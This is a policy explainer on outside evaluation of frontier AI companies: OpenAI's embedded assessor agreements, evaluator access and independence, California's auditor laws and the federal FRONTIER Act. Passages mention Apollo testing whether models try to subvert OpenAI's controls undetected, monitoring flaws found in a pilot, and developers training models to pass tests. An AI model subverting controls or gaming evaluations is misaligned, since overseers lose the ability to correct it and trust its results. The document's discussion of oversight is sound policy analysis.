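OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's post, which promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training.

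The four assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that they don't try to do so even under strong tests, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run and query the checkpoints. The research lab Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and may return for about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models as they train.

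The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings without approval, after narrow redactions it can dispute |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
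| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after redactions whose effect it can explain |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Its findings, after redactions |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

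The biggest practical difference from Anthropic is in how evaluators can talk to staff. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it to publish that. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. That gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, but an engineer still couldn't raise a concern quietly.

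None of the assessors can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such messages can show what staff knew and when, which was one of the main questions left open after the Hugging Face breach. However, much of what people say in them is unreliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw informal Slack polls at Anthropic in which staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and treated the answers as very weak evidence.

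Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. This is slightly too harsh, since Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect subversion, and METR may carry out a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring if METR and OpenAI can agree on its scope. But even a monitor that works perfectly does no good if the people on call ignore it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also notes that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's work will be narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October.

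OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The agreements still fall well short of what Altman promised, though they give outsiders more than the law requires, and Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

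### The dismissals at OpenAI

Before announcing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI apparently dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether this justified the dismissals.

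The researchers have used the episode to question OpenAI's commitment to outside evaluation. Mikita Balesni wrote that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back. Both had just lost their jobs and had reason to be bitter, but the published terms support their point about access.

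It's unclear from the terms whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI may have had a good reason to enforce its rules on confidential information, especially with more outsiders about to arrive. Even so, employees now have an obvious reason not to tell assessors awkward facts. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a rule on what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

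### Too few evaluators

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expected that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents and that whatever they didn't reach would go unreviewed.

METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of work for one person, on a single question. Anthropic's August argument about misalignment alone has eight main claims. If each took as much work to check, a team of six would need about 37 weeks. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish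 a risk report at least every six months, so the next report would appear before the team had finished with the last one. Some claims would be quicker to check, and evaluators can have AI do some of the reading, but METR's experience at OpenAI shows that they would have to check its work carefully.

Hiring more evaluators will be hard. METR relies on donations from individuals and philanthropies and on support from public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as companies that are preparing to sell shares and can offer staff a stake. Those companies may also want to buy the evaluation firms. OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion before the two signed their agreement, and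 Goodfire declined. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect trade secrets, but the industry would then need more evaluators.

### What the evaluators have changed so far

The OpenAI agreements are too recent to have produced reports, and METR's embedded team had been at Anthropic for less than two months by early December. Most of the evidence about what evaluators can achieve with deep access therefore comes from earlier, separate work.

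METR's study of Anthropic shows one clear benefit of giving outside evaluators access to private material. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but readers without access to the private version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

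The effect on the companies' decisions has been smaller. METR's criticism earlier in the year led Anthropic to revise a risk report. In October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a summer pilot, and OpenAI says it has fixed them (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). These are improvements, but no published finding is known to have stopped either company from training or releasing a model. In the most important recent disagreement, over whether Anthropic's models had crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research, Anthropic kept to its own judgment.

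An evaluator could influence a company's decision without outsiders knowing, for instance if the company dropped a risky plan because it expected METR to object. To reveal such influence, companies could publish each recommendation they receive, what they did about it, and when.

### Bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot dangers before they reach the public. The comparison is a good argument for putting evaluators inside AI companies, which, like large banks, know more about their own risks than any outsider does. But Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, and the differences are large.

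In the United States, resident bank examiners work for public agencies such as the Federal Reserve. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and it must by law show them its records. If they find a serious weakness, their agency can order the bank to fix it and impose a fine if it doesn't. METR's team is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and no law prevents the company from ending the arrangement. If Anthropic disagrees with a finding, METR can publish its objections but can't order the company to make changes.

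Unlike bank examiners, METR can tell the public what it thinks. The law keeps most of what examiners find confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run on a bank. Publicity might put more pressure on an AI company than a private letter would, particularly before the company sells shares. But it works only if customers, investors or politicians care about the finding, and New York's experience with published hiring audits suggests they may not.

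Legal power doesn't guarantee good supervision either. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after its supervisors identified many of its weaknesses, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they did not act forcefully enough. Giving AI evaluators the powers of bank examiners would help only if someone was willing to use them.

### Credit-rating agencies and pooled funding

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. A bank could approach several agencies and hire the one that seemed likely to give the best grade, so a strict agency risked losing business. The US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models of the housing market were also to blame, but the agencies had little reason to look for faults in them.

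Accenture's position at Anthropic is similar. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). An unfavourable report could therefore hurt an important business relationship as well as the evaluation contract. The comparison fits METR less well because METR isn't paid, but it still needs the companies' goodwill to get access.

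Companies can benefit from choosing their evaluators even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of three independent evaluators has a 30% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A company that has to accept whichever evaluator it is given gets a favourable report 30% of the time. If it can consult all three in private and publish only the best report, it gets one 66% of the time:

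1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 0.66

Anthropic has proposed ways to prevent this. In its September announcement, it said that money for evaluators should come from a pooled or government fund, and that it was paying Accenture itself only because neither existed yet. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had proposed rules in June that would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would create a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient. Under a pooled system, each developer might pay a share of its revenue into the fund, and an independent board would choose who evaluates whom. Anthropic then couldn't cut off an evaluator's income or replace it for criticising the company.

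If the companies appointed the board, they could still collectively favour lenient evaluators. American lawmakers considered a similar assignment system for rating agencies after the financial crisis, but regulators never adopted it, and the companies that issue securities still usually pay for the ratings. A fund would also solve only the problem of payment, so an AI company could still refuse to let in its assigned evaluator, or show it very little, unless the law required more.

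## California's auditor laws and the federal FRONTIER Act

In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires AI companies to have an audit. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require yearly audits of developers that spend heavily on AI. It would also require the largest developers to give licensed assessors access to their records, staff and systems.

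### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 requires the larger frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they must also review the framework every year, publish the results of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and every three months send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

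New York's RAISE Act, as amended, will require much the same from January 2027. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Under both laws the company writes the framework, tests its own models and reports its own results. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits.

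Supporters of audits think such disclosures tell the public too little. If a company reports that its new model can't help an amateur attack a power station, readers can't tell how hard the testers tried, or whether an earlier draft of the report was less confident. The attorney general can punish a false statement, but only after finding out that it is false. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would only partly help, because some details have to stay confidential and others make sense only to experts. An auditor could read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use.

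### Rules for auditors in California

Newsom signed both auditor laws on 9 September. AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) covers audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or carry out these audits.

Registered auditors can't check their own earlier work or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence, although they can charge a reasonable fee. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at that company in the past 12 months. They have to report the evidence for each result and anything they were unable to examine. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, which can remove the auditor from the register.

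Legislators weakened one of these rules. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job at an AI company the day after signing a favourable report on it.

The register will list auditors but not their audits. Auditors give their reports to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish them. California therefore won't have the public repository of reports that researchers recommended for New York City.

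The second law, SB 813, creates a higher status that auditors can choose to apply for. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to assess them. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, with advice from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organisation can accept the market rate from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

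SB 813 contains little about how safe an AI system should be. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law creates no commission, and its only set of criteria is for assessors. The public will therefore learn from a designation that an assessor is competent and independent, but not what an AI system had to do to pass its assessment.

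SB 813 also states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, but developers do have an incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that the developer had an audit to a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to move faster, which brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

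### What the governor's experts recommended

The same order gave four experts two months to propose stronger laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Newsom asked them to consider placing a verification organisation inside each frontier company to check the company's safety framework. The experts were Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford University; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer.

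The state published its report on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that the state, not companies, should set baseline standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also says that the state should be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

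CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Other proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and make companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

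The report covers only catastrophic risks, not harms such as job loss and discrimination. Its co-authors argue that once the state has credentialed auditors for catastrophic risks, it will be easier to test for other harms.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom will soon leave office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he doesn't mention mandatory audits in the statement CalMatters quotes.

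### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. Their text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
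| Large frontier developer | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework, and have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed organisation continually assess whether the company's safety measures are adequate |

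The spending test would cover some companies that SB 53 misses, such as a new developer that has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million in sales. A developer with no product to sell would still be in the lowest tier, however much it spent.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models that need less computing power.

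Each year, a large developer hires an outside auditor, who must have experience with frontier model safety but doesn't need a licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and talk to staff, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework and how well its internal controls work. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

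Very large developers must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain which tests and measurements it will use. It reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the organisation has seven days to say so. It must also examine the risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

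### Compliance and adequacy

The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the licensed assessor judges whether the company's safety measures are good enough, so a company can pass one review and fail the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* points out that for developers in the middle tier, nobody would closely evaluate the merits of the framework.

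Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 90% of a set of hacking challenges. Its new model completes 85%, so the company releases it without the extra safeguards. A compliance auditor would find that the company kept its promise. An adequacy assessor would ask whether a model that scores 85% is already dangerous, and whether the challenges resemble real attacks.

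If a company promises to test every internal version of its models within 24 hours but takes 30 hours several times, it could fail a compliance audit even if it is more careful than a company that promises less. Compliance audits can therefore encourage companies to promise little or to write vaguely. The FRONTIER Act limits this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A company that makes a major change to its framework must also publish its reasons.

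Compliance is much easier to check than adequacy, because the auditor can compare dates and scores in the company's records with its written promises. An assessor judging adequacy has to infer risk from tests.

The bill's definition of "adequate" makes this harder. A developer's safety measures are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the assessor puts the chance at 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and the model fails. No current test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so two competent and honest assessors could easily disagree. The definition also allows benefits to a developer's customers to offset a danger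 to people who never use the model.

Assessors have some reason to be strict. They can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out not to have been acceptably safe, unless they had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This rule could also lead them to recommend a long list of fixes to protect themselves. Lawsuits would pose little risk to them, because victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by an assessor's willful misconduct.

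After an unfavourable report, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the assessor has another seven to judge whether that is enough. The bill doesn't require the developer to carry out the recommendations, but it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. If a developer's safety measures are inadequate but its models pose no imminent danger, whether it must fix them would depend largely on the Under Secretary's rules, which haven't been written.

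### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would also block existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is aimed at. State attorneys general could instead receive the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law.

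California's two auditor laws would probably remain in force under the FRONTIER Act, because they regulate auditors rather than developers. But the state couldn't require developers to get the independent testing that its experts recommended in November. California might still be able to adopt an emergency shutdown power, because that isn't in any of the three areas. New York City could keep its rules on hiring software, since the bill lets states and cities regulate how employers and other users deploy AI.

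The FRONTIER Act doesn't delay its ban on state laws, but it would give developers a year to publish their first federal framework. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, California might have to stop enforcing SB 53's framework rules up to a year before the federal ones applied.

Licensed assessments would take longer. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. Even if the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation then, very large developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2028. The duty to hire one wouldn't begin until a licensed organisation had the capacity to take on a client.

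The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from June, also proposed licensed assessors. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Texas Republican Chip Roy called its override of state laws a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. The FRONTIER Act kept a version of that override but still has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

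The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, and in September Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair of the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make this difference visible. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and the audit covers more of the company.

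Imagine that a company says it monitors its AI agents and that its staff act on every serious alert:

- At level 1, the best that auditors currently do, they rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. They might conclude that the monitoring tool catches most of the test attacks they try.
- At level 2, they see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. They might read the alert records, interview the staff on call and conclude that people usually responded.
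- At level 3, they would take still less on trust and examine all the relevant systems and procedures. They might conclude that the monitoring covers every place where the agents run, though they still couldn't exclude a well-hidden exception.
- At level 4, they could rule out significant deception, such as a group of agents that the company had deliberately kept off its records.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally possible, so even a strict law couldn't currently secure an audit that rules out a company deceiving its auditors. The access that the FRONTIER Act gives licensed assessors looks closest to level 2, although the bill doesn't use these levels. The bill requires each assessment report to describe any important limits on what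 the assessor could see.

The paper also proposes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before starting their new jobs. As passed, AB 1405 restricts moves from a company to its auditor but sets no waiting period for moves the other way. Several employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and these organisations could gain work if audits became mandatory. That is a reason to examine the paper's case carefully, but few people outside such organisations know how these assessments work in practice.

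### Arguments over mandatory audits

OpenAI has supported part of this agenda, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to go further than the FRONTIER Act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

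David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example because new competitors can't afford to comply. Cost alone is a weak argument against the FRONTIER Act. A company in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so even a $50 million assessment would add only about 1.5% to its annual AI spending. Amodei's waiting period would also slow the leading companies most, which could help their rivals catch up.

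The charge is stronger about who writes the standards. California's working groups must include engineers from AI companies, who know the technology but may favour tests their employers already pass. The FRONTIER Act also lets each developer choose among licensed assessors, whereas California's experts suggested the state might assign them.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat in the House, would prefer the government to review models itself. Government reviewers don't depend on companies for fees or future invitations, but politicians control their budgets, and the White House has already told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or can move fast enough. The FRONTIER Act has private organisations assess the companies, while the government licenses the assessors and issues emergency orders.

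Mandatory audits could also create a bottleneck because so few evaluators are qualified. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, raised a similar concern about an early version of AB 1405 in 2025. It considered audits costly and the auditing industry still immature, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Depending on how regulators interpret "financial interest", Accenture's large business with Anthropic could disqualify it from auditing the company. Regulators would also have to decide whether METR can keep accepting free use of companies' models.

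The FRONTIER Act eases the shortage by letting a licensed organisation subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result. An accounting firm could hold the licence and hire biologists or hacking experts as needed. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on whether there are enough assessors and how independent they are.

More evaluators wouldn't guarantee better audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies may have their models tested just to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors may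 then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes.

New York City's hiring audits support O'Shaughnessy's warning, but the city's law fixed the calculation in advance and set no pass mark. An adequacy assessor has more freedom to look for problems the company would rather not discuss. Developers may still train their models to pass the tests. The FRONTIER Act requires assessors to plan how their methods will keep up with the technology. Assessors could also keep some test questions secret or change them without notice.
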